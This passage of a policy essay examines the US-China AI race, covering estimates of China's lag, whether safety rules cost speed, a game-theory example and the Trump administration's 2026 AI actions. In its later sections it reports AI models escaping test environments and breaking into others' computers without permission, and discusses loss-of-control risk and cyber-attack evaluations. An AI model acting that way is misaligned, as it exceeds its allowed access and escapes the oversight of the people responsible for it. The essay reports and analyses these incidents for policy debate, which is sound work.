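The standards-setting version of the argument depends on winning customers abroad. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits too. It argues that countries which build on American chips and models will stay with them, and that countries which cannot get them will turn to America's rivals. It calls failing to meet this demand an "unforced error". Smith similarly told the Senate that "the fastest first mover" would probably win the contest to spread AI abroad.

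Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned of "another Huawei", referring to the Chinese company whose telecoms equipment spread through many countries before the United States began urging people to remove it. In her view, the better technology can lose if it arrives late. Her worry differs from Mast's because a country could be months ahead in research even though most of the world had bought Chinese technology.

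Bessent also gives a diplomatic reason for staying ahead. He said in June 2026 that China is willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (the article is on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office). Bessent thus treats talks with China as a reason to go faster, while Sanders wants talks so that both countries can slow down.

### What China would do with the lead

To make this argument, officials have to show both that China is trying hard to lead in AI and that a Chinese lead would be bad for everyone else.

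For the first, they can cite China's own target of leading the world by 2030. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, adds evidence of smuggling and theft. At a hearing on 16 April 2026, he said China would "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot", Quaggin reports in *China willing to 'buy' or 'steal' US tech to get ahead*. He pointed to a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case the Justice Department had announced the month before. If the charges hold up, it would be the largest export-control violation in American history, according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026).

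Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, was a witness at that hearing. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, put China's best models about seven months behind America's. He attributed much of China's progress to distillation, in which a developer opens many accounts with a rival's model, asks it millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had counted over 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In January a jury had convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of AI secrets for China's benefit.

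Ding's conviction is the best established of these, because prosecutors had to prove his guilt in court. The distillation figures come from a company that competes with the accused, and Mahmood concedes that it is hard to say how much distillation has sped up Chinese AI. He still argues that it matters, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady few months for years, as you would expect if they were copying.

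Evidence of theft shows that China wants to catch up, but it is less useful for predicting how China would behave if it led. For that, officials rely mainly on what the Chinese government already does. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that authoritarian regimes had used AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He reminded his audience of the cheap security cameras and 5G equipment that such regimes sell abroad, and warned that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, told Moolenaar's hearing that if Chinese models win, "we face a future filled with censorship and surveillance" (Office of Representative André Carson, *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*).

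Mast expects any chip sold to a Chinese company to end up helping the Chinese military. In June 2026, he said that computing power for civilian use "is the same compute" that the army will use, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). Mahmood went further and testified that Iran had recently attacked American forces with weapons powered by Chinese AI. He cites a newspaper story whose headline supports only the weaker claim that Chinese firms were marketing intelligence on American forces.

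Banks calls it a "moral race" for these reasons. Mast compared AI to the spider that bit Peter Parker, because it gives people superpowers and could create a hero or a villain depending on who gets them. Unlike the other versions of the argument, this moral one gives people outside the United States a reason to want an American victory. A French or Kenyan official has no particular interest in American military supremacy, but might well prefer not to depend on a state that censors its own citizens.

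### Why caution is supposed to cost speed

Vance's Paris speech is the best-known statement of the fourth premise. He gave it at the third of the summits that began at Bletchley Park, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and told the audience to build power plants and chip factories.

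Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives his reasons in full. Vance said heavy regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" and hurts small firms most. He said the European Union's privacy law had saddled them with endless legal costs, and some had simply blocked European users instead. He also argued that the companies asking for safety rules are very often the ones that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whom the rules would protect. None of these arguments depends on a race with China, though the race makes mistakes in regulation more harmful.

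Near the end, Vance described holding the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. He added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He therefore puts safety second, which is a milder position than the line about hand-wringing suggests.

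Cruz offered Congress evidence from the 1990s, when the United States regulated the internet lightly, including a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, while European governments regulated heavily. By his figures, the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50% larger. European firms get only 6% of the world's funding for AI startups, about a tenth of what American firms get. However, Cruz credits the growth gap to shale oil and gas as well as technology, so only part of it can be evidence about regulating software. He also compared the United States with Europe rather than China, and did not show that China regulates AI more lightly than the United States does.

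The White House's Action Plan applies this premise to regulation. It says that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws before sending it federal AI money. When Trump unveiled the plan, he applied the same reasoning to copyright, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every book or article their models learn from because "China's not doing it" (Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*).

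In a White House release (2025), Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, concluded from all this that "winning the AI Race is non-negotiable". Rosen (2026) reported in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* that Moolenaar wants a "decisive lead". But Banks and Mast call the contest an "indefinite race", and if they are right, "winning" means staying ahead for as long as it lasts.

### How the same argument leads to opposite policies

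The first three premises imply that the American lead matters, but they don't specify where it comes from or what might destroy it. Each politician can answer those questions with the policy he or she already knows best. Roll Call's Mollenkamp found politicians throughout Congress doing this in early 2026.

Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said that the United States was "in an AI arms race with China" while his committee was considering a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr called for more coal in response. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, is also worried about electricity, citing figures that American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, over 4% of the national total. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America's AI Future*, he argued that China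 plans its power supply and its data centres together, while the United States is held up by permits.

Mast thinks the danger is selling AI chips to China. He said in January that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, makes such good ones that China "would likely overtake us" if it could buy them freely. He thinks China cannot replace them, because when its factories try to make a hundred advanced chips, "they're lucky if they get 30 of them to work". He therefore wants Congress to have a say over chip sales, as it does over arms sales. "I would not sell a fighter jet to China," he told a Republican breakfast in February, according to the Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, has his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, Mollenkamp reported.

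Others think selling chips abroad is how America wins. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, told Roll Call that one theory is to stop China from developing the technology and another is to get it to depend on American technology. The second fits David Sacks's view that market share is the measure of winning. Moolenaar also says China is "dependent on our tech stack", but he takes that as the reason to cut it off. They disagree about whether that dependence gives the United States control over China or lets China use American technology to develop its own replacement.

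Both sides can cite the Action Plan, which recommends exporting the whole American AI stack to allies and denying advanced computing power to adversaries. At Mast's hearing, the economist Oren Cass opened with a firm statement about keeping that power from foreign adversaries, then said he had copied it word for word from the administration's plan. His point was that the administration was departing from its own plan, since by then it was letting some chips go to China.

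House events over two days that April show how broadly the argument can be applied. On 15 April, industry witnesses told a subcommittee that beating China required better chip policy, and Democrats attacked the administration for undermining the CHIPS and Science Act, Biden's law to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States (Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026)). The next day, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened a roundtable on AI and American power by urging leaders to embrace AI for growth, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026).

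At Moolenaar's hearing the same day, Carson and Mahmood both cited the statistic that 38% of the top AI researchers in America come originally from China, but they drew opposite conclusions. Carson argued that the country needs immigrants and that Trump's $100,000 fee on skilled-worker visas was helping Beijing. Mahmood, in his written testimony, saw a security problem, because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence. Both might be right, in which case the United States has to decide how much espionage it will tolerate in exchange for talent, and the race argument does not settle that question.

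Carson also complained about cuts to university research and about the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. "Killing Claude doesn't help us beat China," he said. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that politicians use the race to "unlock" all sorts of policies that Congress should judge on their merits.

### Can the United States be careful and still win?

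Some politicians accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told PBS News in September 2026 that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing the race (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race*, 2026). By then AI researchers had resigned over safety and some industry leaders were asking for more oversight, which makes it harder to claim that only outsiders want safeguards.

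Carson's position is a little different because he treats safeguards as a benefit of winning the race. He thinks that if American models keep their lead, "the American people will get to decide on the rules of the road", including protections for workers and civil rights. The risk is that these safeguards never arrive, because in an indefinite race somebody can always say it is too early for them.

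Even the Action Plan uses the race to justify some safety measures. It calls for the government to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It reasons that because the United States is ahead, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what US adversaries will soon have. The plan also calls for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The administration was therefore willing to accept a binding rule where it thought the danger was serious enough.

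How cautious a country can be depends on the size of its lead and on how quickly a small lead brings an advantage. With a seven-month lead, a country could spend a month testing each new model before release and still be about six months ahead, so long as the delays did not add up. Warner's position is easy to defend on those numbers, but much harder if Mast is right that even a six-day lead matters.

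## Does the race argument hold up?

The race argument works only if China is running the same race, a lead lasts long enough to be useful, and safety rules slow development enough to endanger that lead. There is now a fair amount of evidence on all three conditions, and it is mixed.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

At John Moolenaar's April 2026 hearing on Chinese theft of American AI, Kyle Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, testified that Chinese policymakers do not share Silicon Valley's goal of achieving AGI. He said they mainly want Chinese industry and public services to adopt AI, and that this is the purpose of both the 2017 national plan and a newer programme called AI Plus.

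China does have what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program", but its aim is to make chips without foreign suppliers. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of it.

American companies also spend much more. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. These figures suggest that China is not keeping pace with the US, but they are poor evidence of its intentions, because export controls keep Chinese labs short of chips and the labs have less money. Chan himself says they concentrate on efficient models "largely out of necessity". DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg story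 reporting that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, goes further than Chan. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him and largely agree. They do not yet see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and have an interest in competitive policies.

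They add that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public". A secret programme might be hard to detect from outside, at least for a while, and national plans and Xi Jinping's speeches contain only what the leadership is willing to say.

Intentions can also change. If Beijing decided next year that superintelligence mattered, it could redirect many of the chips, engineers and power stations that it has assembled for other purposes. Rendall and colleagues accept this but think American talk of a race might itself change Beijing's mind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each country arms because it cannot be sure of the other, and so gives the other a reason to arm. China's present behaviour is consistent with both views.

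If Chan is right about the present, though, deregulating the frontier companies is an odd remedy. A rule that made OpenAI and Anthropic test their best models for another month would hardly slow a hospital that is still learning to use last year's model. The delay would matter much more in a sprint to superintelligence, but Chan thinks the Chinese government is not in one.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

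The US government's own estimate is about eight months. It comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about as able as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It adapted a method from school exams called item response theory, using the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. In this method, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. On the same scale, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

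DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of only two months. Its estimate differs from CAISI's because the two used different tests. On three sets of competition maths problems, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so there was hardly any room for a gap to show. On a private software test that CAISI built, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests in advance.

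Headline percentages need the same care. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). When two scores are near 100%, a 3% difference can hide many months of work, because the test no longer has questions hard enough to separate the models.

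Estimates in months agree rather better:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has never been less than four months or more than 14.
- Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. It found that two Chinese models perform like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.
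- In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap may reach nine months. He attributed this partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Some lower figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Epoch AI also found that this gap has averaged four months since January 2026. American companies release open models too, so the figure doesn't measure how far China is behind the United States.

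### Does a lead last?

The United States has stayed ahead for more than three years, but Chinese models have matched each advantage within months. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, bases part of his case against deregulation on this pattern. He attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a month of extra speed does more for national security than any oversight could. He says the belief makes sense only if a burst of speed turns into a lasting lead, if rules cause delays long enough to matter, and if arriving first brings more security than rushing destroys, and he rejects all three conditions.

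He thinks AI spreads too fast for a burst of speed to have lasting effects. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022, so a follower pays far less than the leader did. Knowledge also spreads when researchers publish their methods or change jobs, and when secrets leak. A breach at OpenAI in 2023 exposed details of how the company develops AI.

Abiri's figures for the gap are less convincing now. He cites its fall from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025 on a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Since then the gap, measured in months, has neither closed nor widened much. He is right that a burst of speed gains a country only a few months, but it can apparently keep that lead if it keeps up its pace.

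Chinese labs stay close to American ones partly by copying them. Chan told Moolenaar's committee that distillation is a serious problem, but that it can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Chinese labs also publish methods that American researchers recognise as real innovations.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, may show the limits of distillation. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers told the model to attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the weakness. That is plausible, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against such requests, and a model trained on their refusals would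 learn little about hacking.

Stealing a model's weights would be far more effective, because the thief would get the finished model at once. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had undermined its security. Ord expects key ideas in AI to leak even from a project guarded like Los Alamos, which would leave the leader in a race little time for the safety work it had put off. Spending an extra month on protecting its weights would shorten a company's lead by a month but might preserve the other seven.

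People who want to hurry have a good answer to all this: the next eight months may matter much more than the last eight. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters agree with Mast that a lead in AI can produce a larger lead, and they expect that nobody could then catch up. If, for illustration, AI made research five times faster and American labs reached this point eight months before Chinese ones, they would make 40 months' worth of progress at today's pace in that time. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that a leader could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely.

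This answer also depends on the leader being able to control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues treat belief in that control as the main difference between people who expect one country to dominate and people who expect AI to escape control. In the illustration, engineers would have eight months to deal with 40 months' worth of new safety problems.

### Do safety rules cost much speed?

In January 2025 David Sacks wrote that Biden's AI order had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, to which his answer was "Obviously not." Abiri, who cites the remark, replies that China has had binding rules for generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments and content reviews. Regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, for about six months while they completed the assessment.

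Baidu's experience shows that Chinese companies have to follow rules, and that a clumsy review can cause a serious delay, since six months is most of the American lead. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

His example from medicine has a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, as Congress gave the agency fees and deadlines. So a regulator can become much faster, but a ten-month review of every new AI model would still take longer than America's eight-month lead.

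Abiri also cites a British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. He contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crash, which raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He concludes that how governments regulate matters much more than whether they do. The evidence supports that, but it comes mostly from industries where a few months rarely make a decisive difference.

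A rule's effect on the American lead over China depends on whether it delays each release or slows the research itself. If a company can work on its next model during testing, a month of testing before each release shortens the lead by only one month in total. A rule that slowed American research by 10% while Chinese research continued at the same pace would shorten the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate an eight-month lead in under seven years. The testing that Hawley and Blumenthal propose is closer to delaying releases than to slowing research. Sanders's pause would shorten the lead by a month for every month it lasted.

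Abiri's last objection is that hurrying can make a country less safe even if it wins, because whatever it builds soon reaches everybody else. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits this worry, since it broke through the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Only four publicly released closed models had managed this in the testers' earlier work, and Moonshot was about to make K3 a free download. But a supporter of the race can argue that if Chinese developers were going to build such a model anyway, a lead of a few months gave American companies time to repair their software first.

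### Dangers of the race itself

Abiri accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument, and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. Rendall and colleagues think the race is itself dangerous, for three reasons:

- The United States might lose. At most one country can reach superintelligence first.
- The race might lead to war. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way one counts missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win, or one might attack to stop the other's AI from pulling ahead.
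- People might lose control of the AI that wins, whichever country built it.

The possibility of losing a race is a weak argument for slowing down, since a country that fears losing will usually speed up. The argument works only if the United States can avoid the race altogether, which is why the paper's case depends so much on China not having started yet.

The case about loss of control is stronger. Like Kahl and Mitre, Rendall and colleagues expect a race to the bottom, because ignoring safety makes AGI faster and easier to build. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measures only opinion, and Rendall and colleagues also quote a reviewer of the evidence who found it hard to be extremely confident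 either way. But the argument depends only on the risk being too large to ignore.

In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, a race is particularly dangerous when the rivals are closely matched. If the same is true of the race with China, a larger American lead might make the world safer. In the model, spending on safety can also increase the danger, because developers then release less mature systems sooner.

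In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a larger lead, writing that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use up part of it to get safety right, and then negotiate rules for everyone from a strong position. Rendall and colleagues reply that for this to work, China would have to let America pull ahead without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be weak enough for America to disarm it. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use its lead to improve safety, and they warn that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

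Another reason for doubt is that China might well see Aschenbrenner's offer the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the United States' 1946 offer to put atomic technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to research that Hatz reviews.

Rendall and colleagues' own advice has a similar problem, because China may not match American restraint. They reply that some measures help even if only one country takes them. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about its technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Countries could share AI safety research in the same way, since none gains if a rival loses control of its AI. This is a good answer for safety research, which does little to slow development, but it does not work for a one-sided pause.

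### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two states each decide whether to go fast or be careful. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −40. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning and averages 30. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time and averages 72, while its careful rival averages −12.

A disaster may end the race before anybody wins, in which case each state loses X. The probability of a disaster is 2% if both states are careful, 10% if one goes fast and 20% if both do. If X is 200, two careful states can each expect 98% of 30 minus 2% of 200, which is 25.4. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

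| | Chance of disaster | X = 200 | X = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 2% | 25.4 each | 9.4 each |
| One fast, one careful | 10% | fast 44.8, careful −30.8 | fast −35.2, careful −110.8 |
| Both fast | 20% | −16 each | −176 each |

At X = 200, each state does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Going fast gets it 44.8 rather than 25.4 if its rival is careful, and −16 rather than −30.8 if its rival is fast. In this prisoner's dilemma, both go fast and get −16, although each would get 25.4 if both were careful. The two states could agree to be careful, but either could gain 19.4 by cheating, so they would need a way to check on each other.

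At X = 1,000, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. Even against a fast rival it yields −110.8 instead of −176, so a sensible state would hold back without a treaty. Someone who thinks about superintelligence in these terms can support Sanders's one-sided pause without contradiction.

Against a careful rival, going fast improves the expected result of the race by 35.4 and raises the chance of disaster by eight percentage points, so it is the better choice only while 8% of X is less than 35.4, which means X is below 442.5. Against a fast rival, the gain is 34.8 and the added risk is ten points, so the threshold is X = 348. Between 348 and 442.5, each state wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so each would like to convince the other that it will go fast no matter what. At X = 400, for example, going fast brings 24.8 instead of 21.4 against a careful rival,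 but −56 instead of −50.8 against a fast one.

The likelihood of a disaster matters as much as its size. If all three probabilities were half as large, the switch points would rise to 768 and 967.5. Two officials could then agree that X is 500 and still reach opposite conclusions, since the one who believes the original probabilities should always be careful and the one who believes the lower ones should always go fast. With the rest of the example fixed, the dispute depends on how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is, and better estimates of China's lag in months would not settle it. How bad it would be to lose also matters. With the original probabilities, an official who puts a Chinese victory at −200 instead of −40 should go fast whenever X is below 860.

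The result would also change if Abiri is right that good rules slow a state down only a little. Suppose a state that went fast while its rival was careful won only 60% of the time, because safety work delayed the rival so little. At X = 200, being careful would then be the better choice whatever the other state did, even for an official who thought disaster no worse and no more likely than before.

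## How has the Trump administration described the dangers of AI?

The Trump administration has given several answers about how bad an AI disaster would be and how likely one is. In 2025 its officials treated talk of danger mainly as a threat to American industry. In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that was very good at hacking, some of them wanted the government to see new models before release. In September President Trump called the safety concerns a hoax, and later that month he signed a safety agreement with six technology companies.

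### From hand-wringing to Mythos

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech. He criticized the cost of rules and the motives of the companies that wanted them, but did not try to show that AI was safe. Trump has been similarly critical of regulation in general, telling the United Nations in September 2026 that his administration had worked "from day one" to remove "every single unnecessary regulation", according to Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*.

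Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made that position harder to maintain. Scientific American (2026) reported that White House officials began drafting an order on AI safety partly in response to the model. A draft that Politico published in May would have given the government 90 days to review a powerful model before its release. News reports differ on whether the review would have been compulsory. The Next Web called it mandatory testing, whereas Fortune (2026) called it a voluntary collaboration.

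Trump cancelled the signing ceremony, planned for 21 May, because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A consultant quoted by PPC Land said that industry had pushed back, along with David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI. NOTUS, a Washington news site, described officials as trying to reconcile getting ahead of AI's disruptive effects with going easy on technology companies.

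The order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days and let companies decline it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still calls it the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before deployment, and describes secret tests run by the National Security Agency. PPC Land noted that the order shares the basic idea of the Biden policy Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, that the government should know about powerful models before the public gets them.

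The order deals mostly with hacking, especially attacks on critical infrastructure such as power and water. Sanders was pleased that Trump now admitted the danger was real, but complained that a voluntary order did almost nothing about it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". California Insider reported both reactions.

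### The "hoax" and the new name

By September the break-in at Hugging Face was one of several such incidents. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into somebody else's computers without permission. In response, Trump posted that the safety concerns were a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

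It is hard to take "hoax" literally, because three months earlier Trump had signed an order to protect the country from AI-assisted hacking. He may have meant that people exaggerate the danger to get control of the industry. That would fit his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, in which he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He promised to encourage the technology and said that the Justice Department could rein in companies if needed.

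He also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) pointed out that an overwhelming majority of scientists agree that people are causing climate change. The comparison will therefore persuade only those who already think the scientists are wrong. A sceptic about AI risk could make a better case by pointing out that experts disagree much more about whether AI could escape human control, and that nobody can yet measure the risk the way climatologists measure temperature.

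In the same speech Trump announced that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between that name and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". He made the change official on 29 September by signing an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

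Federal agencies now have to use the new name, "super intelligence," in letters, press statements, websites and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the term means whatever federal law already defines as AI, so what the law covers doesn't change, and that existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old words. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

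The renaming makes the argument about danger harder to follow. Researchers already used "superintelligence" for machines that do not exist yet, and Sanders and Casar had introduced a bill to ban it less than a week before Trump signed the order. The government now also uses "super intelligence" for ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts tax forms. Someone who learned the term from a federal website could reasonably think Sanders wants to ban all AI. There is no sign that Trump intended this confusion. He said he changed the name because of how the old one sounds.

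### What the companies signed

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of several technology companies. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that a company training or deploying frontier models should have:

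- Controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned with its developers' intentions. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check independently.
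- A committee of independent board members who receive reports from everyone above and see that the company acts on them.

A few weeks after calling the safety concerns a hoax, Trump signed a text that asks companies to monitor alignment, a technical term for the concern that people could lose control of AI.

The fourth layer may be the most useful. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the problem, but it needed someone above the executives who would listen to them. A board committee could do this if its members understand the warnings and are willing to delay a product.

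American companies already have a very similar system for their accounts. Since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, listed companies have needed internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a federal board inspects the auditors, whereas under the accord each company picks its own evaluator, who reports to that company's board. AI auditing also lacks agreed standards for deciding whether a model is safe, though the companies have promised to meet regularly to develop some.

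Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that safety advocates replied that a moral commitment is not necessarily enforceable, and that the text lists no consequences for a company that ignores it. The signatories agreed that it "may eventually make sense", in Mascellino's paraphrase, to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei, the signatory who has argued most prominently for slowing down, told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu read this as declaring the job done.

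The accord might be slightly easier to enforce than its critics suggest. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and for years it has brought cases against firms that broke their own published privacy promises. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord but had no outside auditor would run a similar risk. But the commission would have to show that the promise misled customers about something that mattered to them, and the accord's wording about what companies "should" do leaves a lot of room for dispute.

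Trump had political reasons to want an agreement that autumn. Opposition to data centres was growing in many communities, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he described the agreement as "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", and that in the same appearance he repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

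### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Vance, Bessent, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

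In his post, Trump said the Force's first job was to make sure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", followed by protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. He said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, companies that run critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The passages Fortune quotes do not mention loss of control.

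In Trump's first term, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the accounting rules that the accord resembles, so he knows how audits work when a regulator backs them. As head of national intelligence, he also oversees the agencies best placed to find out what China is building. The Force has no new legal powers, because a president cannot create those with a post, so its members can use only the powers their own agencies have.

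### Are the existing powers enough?

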